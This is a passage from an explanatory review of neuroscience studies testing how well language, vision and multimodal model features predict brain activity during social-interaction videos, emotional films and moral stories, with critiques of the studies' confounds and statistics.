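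The features that explained brain responses became more abstract from the back of the brain towards the front. Motion explained unique variance in early visual cortex, and objects, distance and facing did so in the lateral occipital complex, which responds to objects. Only social interaction explained unique variance in the STS. Communication accounted for more than 3% of the variance there beyond every other feature, while joint action, such as dancing together, added almost nothing. But in the posterior STS, the effect of communication appeared in only two of the four people, so the evidence is stronger for regions further forward.

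People who communicate usually move their mouths, and parts of the STS respond to mouth movements, so these movements could explain the result. McMahon and colleagues doubt this because the size and position of the faces were unrelated to how much the people communicated, and because the effect was strongest in the right hemisphere, whereas speech mostly engages the left. Their arguments are reasonable, but they did not include mouth movement as a feature, so they couldn't rule it out directly.

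The brain also may not process a scene strictly in the order of these regions. *A spatiotemporal hierarchy for social interaction perception in the lateral visual stream* combined fMRI with electrical recordings from the scalp, which measure timing much more precisely. Simpler social features appeared in the middle of the pathway before more abstract ones appeared further forward, but in the forward regions, both kinds appeared at about the same time.

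### Captions predict ratings better than brain responses

In *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*, Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models using the same clips, ratings and brain scans. Of these, 348 process still images and eight process video. The language models, about 20 in all, included GPT-2, versions of BERT and embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere.

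The researchers asked 150 people online to describe "the actions and interactions of the people in the video", and used these captions as input to the language models. Each person wrote one sentence about each of 12 clips. Every clip in the main set received at least five captions, and the researchers averaged their embeddings. For the image models, they averaged the features of seven frames from each clip, which discards most information about motion.

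For every model, the researchers then compressed each layer's features to about 4,700 numbers and used ridge regression on the 200 training clips to predict each rating and each voxel's response. They chose the best layer by cross-validation within those clips and tested it by correlating its predictions with the data for the 50 test clips.

Language models took 28 of the top 30 places for predicting the ratings. The table compares the language model with the highest average, a small model called paraphrase-MiniLM-L6-v2, with the highest-placed image model, CLIP ViT-L/14:

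| Rating | Language model | Image model |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the space | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Distance between the people | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Facing each other | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Action directed at an object | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Communicating | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Acting jointly | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Pleasantness | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Emotional intensity | 0.68 | 0.39 |

The image model was much better at predicting whether people faced each other, which a caption writer has little reason to mention. The language model was much better at predicting joint action and emotional intensity. Across all the models, the best predictor of every social or action rating was a language model. On average, though, language models were not significantly better than vision models at predicting communication or actions directed at objects.

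The language models had an advantage over the vision models because a person had already watched each clip and put its social content into words. If the caption says that two women are talking, a language model only has to associate "talking" with communication to predict a high rating, whereas the vision models had to extract this from pixels. The prompt also asked for actions and interactions, so the captions were likely to contain what the raters judged. The results therefore don't show that the language models understand social scenes better. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge the advantage and were surprised that most language models still fell short of the agreement between human raters.

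By contrast, no language model was among the 30 best predictors of brain activity when scores were averaged across regions, and none was the best in any single region. The table shows brain scores for the two models with the highest averages, X3D-S (video) and BEiTv2-base (images). The last column shows scores for the features that McMahon and colleagues had used, which combine human ratings with simple visual measurements.

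| Region and what it is known for | Video model | Image model | Ratings and simple features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex (edges, simple patterns) | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| MT (motion) | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Extrastriate body area (bodies) | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Lateral occipital complex (objects) | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Posterior STS (social interaction) | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Anterior STS (social interaction) | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
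| Fusiform face area (faces; ventral) | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Parahippocampal place area (places; ventral) | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

Many vision models predicted responses in the ventral pathway up to the noise ceiling, but even the best ones did poorly in the lateral stream. Video models clearly outperformed image models in MT and the body area, where motion matters. In the STS, a few ratings and simple visual measurements predicted responses about as well as large neural networks did.

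The language models did statistically significantly worse than the vision models in early visual cortex and in the two ventral regions. The evidence that they are worse in the STS is weaker, because the vision models also did badly there. The study shows more clearly that the language models, which were best at predicting the social ratings, were not similarly successful at predicting brain responses. Video models were best, on average, in the middle of the lateral stream.

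This might seem puzzling. Captions predict ratings of communication, and those ratings predict activity in the STS, so we might expect captions to predict the STS as well. But correlations weaken along a chain. Suppose that predictions from captions have a correlation of 0.6 with the ratings, and that the ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with a voxel. If captions and voxel have nothing else in common, the correlation between them is only 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. If they do have other things in common, it could be anywhere in the range

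0.6 × 0.3 ± √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.3²)),

which runs from −0.58 to 0.94. Knowing the first two correlations therefore tells us very little about the third.

The size of the dataset may also matter. A regression with 4,700 features and 200 clips needs a clean signal to find the right weights. Each rating is an average over at least ten people who largely agreed, whereas a voxel's response is noisier. The regression could therefore find the information about communication in a caption's embedding when it predicts ratings, but miss it when it predicts a voxel. (Vision models face the same difficulty, so this can't explain why they did better than language models in some regions.)

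### Which words matter?

Garcia and colleagues also altered the captions to find out which parts the predictions relied on. They masked the nouns or the verbs, masked everything except the nouns or the verbs, or shuffled the words. Shuffling significantly reduced prediction accuracy for only two ratings, the size of the space and joint action. For most ratings, the models seem to have relied more on which words were present than on how the sentence combined them.

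Disrupting the nouns made predictions worse for most ratings, but not for communication or facing. The communication result makes sense because a verb like "talking" indicates communication whoever is doing it. Disrupting the verbs also made most predictions worse, but not for distance or for actions directed at objects, which a noun like "guitar" can suggest on its own. Both nouns and verbs mattered for predicting responses in most brain regions.

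An earlier conference abstract from the same laboratory, *Language model prediction of visual cortex responses to dynamic social scenes* (McMahon, Conwell and colleagues, 2024), also used captions of three-second social clips. It found, however, that language models predicted responses in the lateral visual cortex better than vision models did. Removing the verbs reduced accuracy there more than removing the nouns. The later paper describes its methods in far more detail and deserves more weight, but the conflicting results suggest that the ranking of language and vision models in this part of the brain depends on the choice of models and analysis.

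Captions do match people's judgements of how similar social scenes are. In *A Large-Scale Study of Social Scene Judgments*, people saw three of the 250 clips at a time and chose the odd one out, focusing on what the people in them were doing. The researchers collected more than 65,000 of these judgements and used RSA to compare them with models, ratings and brain responses. Caption embeddings matched the judgements best, followed by ratings of how intimate the people seemed, then video models. The judgements also matched activity in several lateral regions, most strongly in the body area and the lateral occipital complex, and less strongly in the posterior STS.

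Captions therefore seem to capture much of what people notice and report about a scene, but a brain region may also respond to things they leave out. The caption "a man greets a woman" omits how quickly he raised his hand and whether she leaned away. In *Mid-level motion statistics as a model for social perception*, Zhou and Isik (2026) built features from such details by hand. These features measure how motion in one direction or at one speed relates to motion in another, which can pick up the rhythm of a moving body. They predicted ratings of communication better than simple measures of motion did, and they explained more variance in the body area and the posterior STS. Zhou and Isik did not compare them with captions, so it is unclear how much they would add to what captions already predict.

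### Watching a film with dialogue

Silent three-second clips are an unusual way to encounter people. In a film, viewers see the characters and hear them talk. Both the images and the speech can affect the STS, which lies close to parts of the language network.

Small, Lee Masson and colleagues (2025), in *Varying sensitivity to vision and language across the STS*, scanned 34 people while they watched a 45-minute episode of the BBC series *Sherlock*. All completed a localizer for social interaction, and 25 also completed one for language. In each person, the researchers selected the 5% of voxels in the relevant area that responded most strongly to each localizer.

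The two sets of voxels hardly overlapped. Their Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared voxels divided by the total size of both sets, was 0.05 in the left hemisphere and 0.04 in the right. If each set had 100 voxels, about five would be in both. A model that predicts activity in "the STS" may therefore be predicting activity in language regions, social interaction regions or both.

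The researchers next fitted an encoding model that combined visual and linguistic features. The visual features came from AlexNet, a 2012 image network, and from measurements of motion. The linguistic features came from three models that represent the sound of speech (HuBERT), single words (word2vec) and sentences (sBERT). Visual features best predicted responses in the social interaction voxels. Sentence features also contributed to the prediction, but speech and word features did not. All three kinds of linguistic features predicted responses in the language voxels, but visual features predicted them just as well.

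Surprisingly, visual features predict responses in language regions as well as linguistic features do. The two sets of features had little in common across the episode, so the visual features probably did not predict these responses just by tracking the dialogue. AlexNet's early layers, which respond to edges and textures, improved prediction beyond its later layers in the social interaction voxels but not in the language voxels. The language regions may therefore respond to the meaning of what is on screen. Small and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that the language network is somewhat sensitive to meaningful nonverbal material. However, visual features may have an advantage because a film always has a picture but not always dialogue.

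These linguistic features came from the characters' speech, whereas the captions in the study by Garcia and colleagues described what viewers saw. If one character says "I'm fine" while backing away from another, a transcript contains the words, but a caption would probably mention the movement. We therefore can't tell from the film study how well descriptions of the scenes would have predicted responses in the same voxels.

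Another study of *Sherlock* comes closer to testing this because it used viewers' own descriptions. In *A shared neural code for perceiving and remembering social interactions*, Lee Masson, Chen and Isik (2024) used brain recordings of 16 people who watched an episode and then recounted it aloud in the scanner. They fitted an encoding model to activity during viewing, and one of the model's features was a label for whether a social interaction was on screen. They then used that label's weight to predict activity while people recounted the episode. The predictions worked in parts of the STS in both hemispheres, and best in the right.

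Part of the STS therefore responds to social interactions even when people only remember them. This makes it less likely that captions fail there because the STS responds only to visual detail. However, the researchers labelled the recollections only for social interaction, so other things that go with describing one, such as mentioning more people, may have helped the prediction.

### Did the models fail because they lacked sound?

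Peleg, Almog and colleagues, in *Visual and auditory deep learning models capture neural representations*, object that earlier comparisons, including that of Garcia and colleagues, left out sound, even though much of the STS responds to voices and speech. They combined CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, with CLAP, which learns from sounds paired with text, to predict 17 people's brain responses to *Sherlock*.

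Together, the two models predicted STS activity better than human annotations of five features: whether there was an interaction, whether someone was speaking, whether a character was thinking about someone's mind, how pleasant the scene was, and how intense it was. The sound model predicted the anterior STS better, while the vision model predicted the right posterior STS better. The main pattern in each model's fitted weights also correlated with social interaction (0.62 for vision and 0.72 for sound).

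Sound clearly matters when people watch a film, but it can't explain the poor predictions that Garcia and colleagues found, because their participants watched silent clips. The comparison with the annotations is also uneven, since CLIP alone supplies 768 numbers for each moment of the film and the annotations supply five, some of them yes or no. Even so, in the left anterior STS, the speaking annotation by itself explained about 3% more unique variance than CLIP.

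Peleg and colleagues also tested whether the models needed language. According to *Vision and language representations in multimodal AI models*, some earlier work had found that training a vision model with text improves its match to visual cortex, especially in social regions. One interpretation was that these regions are "language aligned". Peleg and colleagues replaced CLIP and CLAP with DINOv2 and HuBERT, which learn from images or sound without any text. Both replacements predicted the STS slightly better than the originals, explaining about 2 percentage points more variance. Their weights also showed the same main pattern related to social interaction. These results show that a model can predict the STS well without learning from text. They don't show that training with text makes predictions worse, because the models differ in other ways too.

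### Relations and goals

Garcia and colleagues suggest that better models should represent people, objects and the relations between them over time. Malik, Kim and colleagues tested two models of this kind in *Both visual and theory-of-mind computations explain unique variance in the social brain* (2026). They registered their plan in advance and scanned 25 people as they watched ten-second videos of social interactions.

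One model is a graph neural network. It represents the things in a scene as points connected by links and uses visual information about their relations to recognise an interaction. The other works by inverse planning: it assumes that people act to achieve goals and reasons backwards from their movements. In outline,

P(goals | movements) ∝ P(movements | goals) × P(goals).

The left side is the probability of a set of goals given the movements in the video. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The right side is the probability of those movements if the characters had those goals, multiplied by the probability of the goals before the movements were seen. If one character keeps moving into another's path, those movements are likely if its goal is to block the other character, but not if its goal is to help.

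Using representational similarity analysis, Malik and colleagues found that the graph network and the inverse-planning model each explained variance in both the superior temporal sulcus (STS) and the temporoparietal junction, even after they controlled for the other model. This is evidence against a strict division of labour between the two regions. On a common view, the STS processes visual information and passes the results to the theory-of-mind network, which infers what people want, so the graph network should match the STS and the inverse-planning model should match the temporoparietal junction. Exploratory analyses suggested that visual relations matter earlier and inferences about goals later. However, a match with inverse planning does not prove that the brain performs the same calculation.

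### Training a model on the STS

Researchers can also train a model to predict the STS rather than search for one that already does. Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva (2025), in *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition*, trained TVLT, a model with about 90 million parameters that processes video and sound but no text. The training data were brain recordings from six people watching the sitcom *Friends*.

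For each brain image, the model received the preceding 12 seconds of the episode and predicted how the person's STS voxels responded. The researchers then adjusted the model itself to reduce the error, whereas an ordinary encoding model fits only the regression and leaves the network unchanged. They trained a separate copy for each person on the first three seasons. As a control, they trained another copy on the same episodes without brain data, using the model's original training task.

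The researchers tested the models on season four by fitting new encoding models. Brain-tuning improved predictions in the anterior and posterior STS, as well as in the lateral occipital complex, which had not been a target. It did not significantly improve them in the body area. The control model was no better than the original, so watching more *Friends* was not enough. (Some normalised scores were above 1, because the researchers estimated the noise ceiling by predicting one person's brain from the others, which they acknowledge underestimates the true ceiling.)

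Policzer and colleagues also tested whether brain-tuning made the model's features more useful for social tasks. They trained a simple classifier on those features to detect sarcasm in sitcom clips. It was more accurate with features from the brain-tuned models than with those from the original or the control, even after they removed all clips from *Friends*. But brain-tuning brought no overall gain in recognising sentiment and emotion in YouTube videos of people talking to a camera. The benefit may be limited to material similar to the sitcom.

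The study did not include a model tuned to a brain region with no special social role. Such a model might also have become better at detecting sarcasm, since responses in many regions depend on what happens in an episode. Training on brain responses therefore helped with one social task, but the improvement may not have come from anything specific to the STS.

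## Do emotion features from language and vision models predict affective brain responses?

Captions of silent clips predicted how pleasant and how intense people found a scene, but they predicted brain activity much less well. Studies designed around emotion have had better results. In these, features from vision models and multimodal models (which take in images or video as well as text) predict activity in the amygdala and many cortical regions. In one study they did so better than human emotion ratings, probably because the features describe what is on the screen in more detail than a rating scale can. Features can do this without capturing what a viewer feels, and without the model feeling anything.

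### Categories or dimensions

Researchers describe emotions in two main ways. One uses categories, such as fear, joy and disgust. The other rates every emotion on a few continuous scales, chiefly valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how calm or excited it is). Fear and anger score similarly on both, since they are unpleasant and high in arousal, so researchers need further scales, such as dominance, to separate them.

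Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues (2020), in *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed*, compared emotion categories and affective dimensions as predictors of brain activity. Five people watched 2,181 short silent videos in a scanner. In earlier online ratings, some people had reported which of 34 emotions each video made them feel, and others had rated it on 14 dimensions, including valence and arousal.

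An encoding model with the 34 categories predicted activity better than one with the 14 dimensions in 368 of 370 brain regions, and its predictions were statistically significant in 73% more voxels. Adding the dimensions to the categories increased the number of significantly predicted voxels by only 1.8%, so the dimensions contributed little beyond what the categories already captured.

The 34 categories could have an advantage over the 14 dimensions simply because more ratings can describe a video in more detail. To check this, the researchers reversed the analysis, predicting ratings from brain activity, and used the predicted ratings to pick the right video out of two, where guessing would succeed half the time. Accuracy was 81.9% with all the categories, 75.4% with 14 categories picked at random, and 68.7% with the 14 dimensions. About half of the categories' advantage therefore came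 from their number.

Many categories also nearly describe what is in the video. "Craving" often means food, and "adoration" often means a small animal. Horikawa and colleagues therefore built two encoding models for comparison, one from an object-recognition network and one from people's labels for the contents, such as "cats", "indoor" and "sports". The emotion categories predicted activity better than both in several frontal regions and in the inferior parietal lobule, which adjoins the temporoparietal junction. The researchers infer that such regions represent either emotional experience or a scene's potential to produce it. But this inference depends on how complete the labels were. If a region responds to something in the videos that the labels missed and the emotion ratings happened to capture, the ratings will also predict its activity better.

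(The study has no noise ceiling, because each person saw each video only once. A second showing would have weakened responses such as surprise.)

### A vision network and the amygdala

That study used human ratings as features. Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, instead used features from EmoNet, an image-recognition network further trained to sort scenes into 20 emotion categories. They ran every fifth frame of the film *500 Days of Summer* through EmoNet and recorded 4,096 features from its second-to-last layer. The brain data came from 20 people who had watched the whole film in a scanner.

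For each person, the researchers used partial least squares regression to link the features to the pattern of activity across about 250 amygdala voxels. This method compresses the features into a small number of combinations (here 20) that vary with the brain responses. Like ridge regression, it helps avoid fitting noise.

The average brain score in the amygdala was 0.046, which was reliably above zero but corresponds to only about 0.2% of the variance. The same procedure gave scores of 0.073 in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the ventral pathway, and 0.217 in early visual cortex. Part of the difference may reflect noisier measurements in the amygdala. But all these scores may be somewhat too high, because the researchers randomly split the data into training and test sets. Neighbouring moments of a film look alike, and so do neighbouring brain images, so a test moment can have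 a near-copy in the training set.

The researchers next gave the fitted encoding models photographs from two standard collections, which large groups of people had rated for valence and arousal. Without scanning any brains at this stage, they tested whether the predicted amygdala response followed the ratings after controlling for colour and for coarse and fine visual detail.

The predicted response rose with valence but not with arousal. Further analysis showed that it rose both as unpleasant pictures became more unpleasant and as pleasant ones became more pleasant. Jang and Kragel conclude that one function of the amygdala is to turn visual input into representations related to valence.

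Jang and Kragel's comparison with the visual cortex makes this less convincing. Encoding models of the visual cortex tracked valence about twice as strongly as those of the amygdala, and they also tracked arousal. EmoNet learned to tell emotional scenes apart, so many weighted combinations of its features will probably track valence to some degree, whichever brain region the weights were fitted to. Jang and Kragel also didn't compare EmoNet with a network trained only to recognise objects, so it is unclear whether training on emotion improved predictions of amygdala activity.

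In a last test, they used an image generator to search for pictures that would maximise the predicted response of each of four amygdala subregions. For three of the four, the predicted response was higher to these pictures than to pictures made for other regions. A classifier identified a picture's target subregion 70% of the time, compared with 27% for pictures made for random groups of amygdala voxels. The encoding models had therefore learned to link different subregions to different visual features. Nobody was scanned while viewing the generated pictures, so it is unknown whether the real subregions differ in this way.

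### When a model's judgements beat human ratings

Du, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, reused the brain recordings of Horikawa and colleagues but took features from models' judgments rather than from their internal activity. They showed a multimodal model, Qwen2-VL 7B, three videos at a time and asked which one evoked a noticeably different emotional response from the other two. A text-only model, Llama-3.1 70B, did the same task with written captions.

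There are about 1.7 billion ways to choose three videos from 2,180, so the researchers used a sample. They took each of the 2,375,110 possible pairs and made three triplets from it, each time adding a different video chosen at random, for a total of 7,125,330 triplets. Qwen2-VL judged all of them, and Llama judged 5.5 million. Each video appeared in roughly 9,800 of Qwen2-VL's triplets.

The researchers then looked for an embedding that would explain the choices. Each video gets a list of 30 numbers, none of them negative. If a, b and c are the lists for three videos, the probability that the first two form the similar pair is

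P(a and b) = e^(a·b) / (e^(a·b) + e^(a·c) + e^(b·c)).

Here a·b is the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose each video has only two numbers, with (1.5, 0) for a kitten, (2, 0) for a puppy and (0, 1.8) for a spider. Then a·b is 3 for the kitten and puppy and 0 for the other two pairs. The probability that the spider is the odd one out is e³ / (e³ + 1 + 1), or about 91%. Training adjusts all the lists to make the model's actual choices as probable as possible, with a penalty that pushes entries towards zero. The resulting lists are a compact summary of the choices, and for Qwen2-VL they accounted for about 92% of the explainable variation in choices left out of training.

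To find out what the 30 numbers stood for, the researchers correlated each with the human ratings. One had a correlation of 0.79 with "craving" and another 0.63 with "adoration", but some had no correlation above 0.2 with any emotion scale.

Finally, they compared embeddings as predictors of brain activity, using both RSA and encoding models. Qwen2-VL's embedding did better than Llama's, and better than human ratings on the categories, the dimensions or both. In the best voxels, its score reached 160% of the score for human ratings, as when a correlation of 0.10 becomes 0.16, but the average was lower. The RSA used only the 1,000 videos whose brain responses an encoding model had predicted best, which could favour that model's features. But the separate encoding analysis also favoured Qwen2-VL.

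Du and colleagues argue that rating scales distort emotion by forcing it into fixed labels, and that millions of simple similarity judgements come closer to how the brain organises emotion. They also argue that a model needs visual experience to match the brain well.

The experiment can't establish the first conclusion, because no people judged how similar the videos were. The researchers simulated the human choices from the old ratings by pairing the two videos with the most similar ratings. These choices add no information to the ratings, and the resulting embeddings predicted brain activity about as well as the raw ratings did. The comparison therefore changed both who judged the videos and how they judged them. Du and colleagues recognise that collecting similarity judgements from people is a necessary next step.

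A simpler explanation is that the model features also capture what each video shows. Suppose a video of a spider in a bathtub and a video of a climber on a ledge both get a fear rating of 80. The brain responses will still differ, since one video shows a small dark animal and the other a cliff. Any description that separates spiders from cliffs will therefore predict the responses better than the ratings do, even if it contains nothing more about fear.

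Several details suggest that the embedding does describe the videos' content. The researchers prompted Qwen2-VL to describe what was in each video before choosing. The regions where its embedding had a clear advantage included high-level visual cortex and an area that responds to motion, along with the temporoparietal junction. The researchers also trained another network to edit videos according to the embedding. Lowering the "sexual desire" value changed a fashion model's underwear into a formal dress, so that value carried information about clothing too.

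A simple classifier using the embedding from Llama, the text-only model, included a video's emotion in its three guesses 72% of the time, compared with 70% using Qwen2-VL's embedding. Llama's embedding was at least as good for recovering the emotions people reported, but worse for predicting brain activity. Qwen2-VL's advantage there probably comes from something other than reported emotion.

This also bears on the second conclusion, because for each triplet Llama received one written caption per video, whereas Qwen2-VL received the video itself. A caption leaves out most of what the camera recorded, so Llama would have been at a disadvantage even if visual training did not change how a model represents emotion. The models also came from different families and differed tenfold in size.

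These results don't depend on the model having feelings. Du and colleagues attribute its judgements to regularities in human language and behaviour, not to experience, although their prompt told it to act as an expert "with the ability to feel specific emotions". A useful control would have the same model pick the odd one out by content alone. If the resulting embedding predicted brain responses just as well, the model's advantage would not come from emotion.

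### How closely do model ratings match what people report?

A model could also predict brain activity better because it captures people's emotions more precisely than their own ratings do. If so, we might expect its judgements to agree closely with people's reports. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues, 2025) measured this agreement without brain data. The researchers asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to estimate how strongly 550 videos would evoke each of 80 emotions. To see how much agreement was possible, they also split the human raters into two groups and compared the groups' ratings.

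They compared the ratings for each video and then, as in RSA, the pattern of similarities among all the videos. They also used a stricter method that hides which video is which. This is like lining up two maps without place names, using only the distances between towns. Each town will be matched to itself if the maps agree in detail, but may be matched to a neighbour if they agree only roughly.

| Measure | Two groups of people | People and Gemini | Chance |
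|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation for each video | 0.31 | 0.37 | about 0 |
| Correlation between patterns of similarity | 0.86 | 0.56 | about 0 |
| Videos matched to themselves | 16.4% | 2.4% | about 1% |
| Videos matched to the right one of ten groups | 66.2% | 50.5% | about 18% |

Gemini's ratings put most frightening videos near other frightening videos, but they did not reproduce the finer arrangement. The correlation between patterns was nearly the same (0.56) in a second set of 2,185 videos, the collection that Horikawa and colleagues drew on. In the first row, Gemini's agreement with people is higher than people's agreement with each other, but this may be because each group had only two raters for each emotion, which made both sets of ratings noisy.

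Gemini did best when a single frame could convey the emotion, as with a needle piercing skin or two small dogs playing. It did badly when the emotion depended on how events unfolded. In one clip, a man kisses a pregnant woman and then repeatedly pushes her against a wall. People reported negative emotions, but Gemini's highest ratings included "romantic" and "sexy". In another, a person on a sled narrowly misses a car. People mostly reported relief, but Gemini rated amusement highest.

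Gemini and Qwen2-VL are different models, so these errors may not occur in both. Still, a multimodal model can evidently describe a video in detail but get the viewer's emotion wrong. A model that predicts brain responses well won't necessarily predict reported feelings well.

### Rating cartoons moment by moment

Qwen2-VL's embedding had 30 numbers derived from millions of judgements, whereas the human ratings came from 9 to 17 people per video. *Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a more even comparison. People and models both rated each moment of a film with one number for valence and one for mental-state content, which is how strongly the film conveyed the characters' thoughts, intentions and emotions.

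The films were *The Present* (3.3 minutes), a ten-minute clip from *Despicable Me*, and a silent version of *Partly Cloudy* (5.6 minutes). Using a joystick, 34 young adults continuously rated the films for mental states and 42 rated them for valence. Three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and LLaDA-V, rated one frame at a time without sound or earlier frames. The researchers then used each set of ratings to predict the brain activity of more than 80 other people per film, mostly children and adolescents.

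After an adjustment for people's slower responses, the models' ratings correlated with the human ratings at an average of 0.43 for valence and 0.27 for mental-state content. The correlations varied widely between films. Without the adjustment, Qwen3-VL's valence ratings correlated with people's at 0.64 for *Despicable Me* but only 0.06 for *Partly Cloudy*. The models agreed with each other more than with people. Mental states may be harder to rate from a still frame because they often depend on dialogue or earlier events. Giving Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 descriptions of earlier frames helped only in some cases.

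The brain results were also mixed. In *The Present*, model ratings significantly predicted activity in more of the 114 brain regions than human ratings did. In *Partly Cloudy*, human valence ratings predicted activity in more regions than any model's did. In *Despicable Me*, human valence ratings did not predict activity in any region.

Huang and colleagues warn against treating these counts as a ranking, because they tested each set of ratings against zero, not against the others. If one set scores just above the threshold for significance in ten regions and another scores just below it, the counts will be ten and zero even though the scores are almost equal. They also shifted all ratings by four seconds to allow for the delay in blood flow. In two of the films, people's ratings already trailed the models' by about four seconds, which may have disadvantaged the human ratings.

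The same group's follow-up, *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is more informative about what the ratings add. It put three sets of features into one regression for 66 people who had seen both *The Present* and *Despicable Me*. The first set contained simple visual features from the first layer of AlexNet. The second came from LLaDA-V's written descriptions of the frames. The third contained human and model ratings of valence and mental-state content, along with the number of people on screen and whether a face was visible.

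The simple visual features predicted activity across much of the brain. The descriptions predicted it in fewer regions, mainly visual areas and areas involved in attention, but also the right posterior STS and the neighbouring temporoparietal junction. The ratings made no significant contribution in any region. This is what we would expect if much of the earlier success of such ratings came from what was visible on the screen. Valence and mental states could still be relevant, because the regression divides weight among features that share information, and the ratings consisted of only six numbers at each moment.

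The follow-up also found that the brain regions associated with valence changed from film to film. During *The Present*, activity in the default-mode network tended to rise in unpleasant moments. During *Partly Cloudy*, nearly all the significant correlations were in the opposite direction and in other networks. Only one region had the same relationship with human valence ratings in all three films, compared with 12 regions for mental-state content.

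This may be because valence correlates with different features in different stories. In *The Present*, people reported stronger mental-state content in pleasant moments, but in the other two films they reported it in unpleasant ones. A region that responds only to mental states would therefore appear to respond more to pleasant moments in the first film and to unpleasant moments in the others. Results from a single film, including the amygdala study's, could be confounded in the same way.

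### Depicted, inferred and felt

A scene can involve three different emotions: the one it depicts, the one the viewer infers in a character, and the one the viewer feels. For example, when a villain smiles at the hero, the face shows happiness, but the viewer may infer that the villain is furious and feel afraid. The three emotions often coincide, since a sad face usually belongs to a sad character and tends to sadden the audience. When they do, a feature that tracks one of them will also predict brain responses to the others.

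Saarimäki, Nummenmaa and colleagues (2025) tried to separate perceived from felt emotion in *Cerebral topographies of perceived and felt emotions*. Fifty women watched nearly two hours of film scenes in a scanner. Another 16 women rated the same scenes twice, once for the emotions the characters displayed and experienced, and once for their own. The two sets of ratings were related to brain activity in partly different ways. Felt emotion was more strongly associated with activity in the temporoparietal junction, the front of the prefrontal cortex, the cerebellum and the thalamus.

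The temporoparietal junction, although part of the theory-of-mind network, was more closely associated with the raters' own feelings. *Inferior Frontal Gyrus Activation Underlies the Perception of Emotions*, a study of music, instead linked felt emotion to the precuneus, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe, and perceived emotion to parts of the frontal lobes. Saarimäki and colleagues connect the precuneus with evaluating what one sees and hears. Felt emotion seems to involve somewhat different brain activity from depicted or inferred emotion, but researchers have no agreed map for telling them apart by location.

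The studies of emotion features differ in which kind they measure:

| Study | What the features record | Kind of emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Horikawa and colleagues | How online raters felt | Felt, but by other viewers |
| Jang and Kragel | Visual features useful for sorting scenes by emotion | Depicted |
| Du and colleagues | A model's choice of the video with a different emotional effect | Depicted, plus a guess at what viewers feel |
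| Huang and colleagues, valence | People rated the clip; models rated the visible characters | Unclear for people; depicted or inferred for models |
| Huang and colleagues, mental states | How strongly characters' mental states came across | Inferred, but not which emotion |
| Saarimäki and colleagues | Characters' emotions and raters' own, separately | Depicted and inferred together; felt by other viewers |

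Some of the disagreement between people and models in the cartoon study may come from differences in the wording of their instructions. A model that judges the character might give a frame of the smiling villain a high valence rating, while a person who judges the clip might give it a low one.

None of these six comparisons used ratings from the people in the scanner. Horikawa and colleagues acknowledge that their viewers may have felt differently from the online raters. They also acknowledge that some of the regions they found overlap with the theory-of-mind network, so activity there might reflect a prediction of how someone else would feel. They suggest adding physiological measures that indicate a viewer's own emotion.

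Without such measures, features taken from a video are the same for everyone who watches it. An encoding model can give them different weights for a person who enjoys horror films and a person who hates them. But its inputs don't include how either person felt during a particular scene, so it can't account for a scene that bored the horror fan.

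## Do language model embeddings match brain responses to moral scenarios?

Unlike the emotion studies, studies of moral judgement usually record the opinion of the person in the scanner. People read about an act, then press a button to rate how wrong it was. Researchers can therefore compare a language model's embeddings with the brain activity of people who are making moral judgements.

Few studies have tested this. In the most detailed one, language models predicted brain activity during moral scenarios, but no better in regions associated with morality than in regions associated with vision. This gives little reason to think the predictions reflected the scenarios' moral content. A newer preprint reports a closer match, but scenarios that differ morally usually also differ in subject and wording, and either difference could produce the match.

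### Stories about accidents and intentions

The brain recordings that researchers use most often come from MIT and Boston College. Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues (2013), in *Decoding moral judgments from neural representations of intentions*, asked whether brain activity distinguishes deliberate harm from accidents. In their first experiment, 23 people read 60 short stories addressed to "you". Each story appeared in four parts: the background, the action, the outcome and finally the intention. In one, the reader's cousin is allergic to peanuts, and the ending says either "you had no idea" or "you definitely knew". The person then rated the act from 1 to 4. (Koster-Hale and colleagues describe this as a rating of blame, while later papers on the same recordings describe it as a rating of moral wrongness.)

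Of the 60 stories, 24 described harm, such as poisoning or insults, and 12 were neutral. The other 24 described violations of purity, such as drinking human blood or sex between adult siblings. Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017), in *Illuminating the conceptual structure of the space of moral violations*, give the average wrongness ratings for a slightly different group of 39 people:

| Kind of act | Accidental | Intentional |
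|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 1.70 | 3.67 |
| Psychological harm | 1.71 | 3.17 |
| Incest | 1.93 | 3.50 |
| Contamination | 1.47 | 2.39 |

Koster-Hale and colleagues analysed only the harmful and neutral stories. They used a localizer to find four theory-of-mind regions in each person, then split each person's recordings in half. If a region distinguishes intentional from accidental harm, its activity pattern for intentional harms in one half should resemble the other half's pattern for intentional harms more than the other half's pattern for accidental harms.

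Only the right temporoparietal junction passed this test. Across three experiments with 53 people, patterns from the same kind of harm had an average correlation of about 0.74, compared with 0.67 for patterns from different kinds. The difference is small but appeared in each experiment, even though the stories expressed intention differently. The first experiment varied whether "you" knew a fact, while the other two varied what a character believed, for example that some ground beef was safe or that it was rotten. A particular phrase is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

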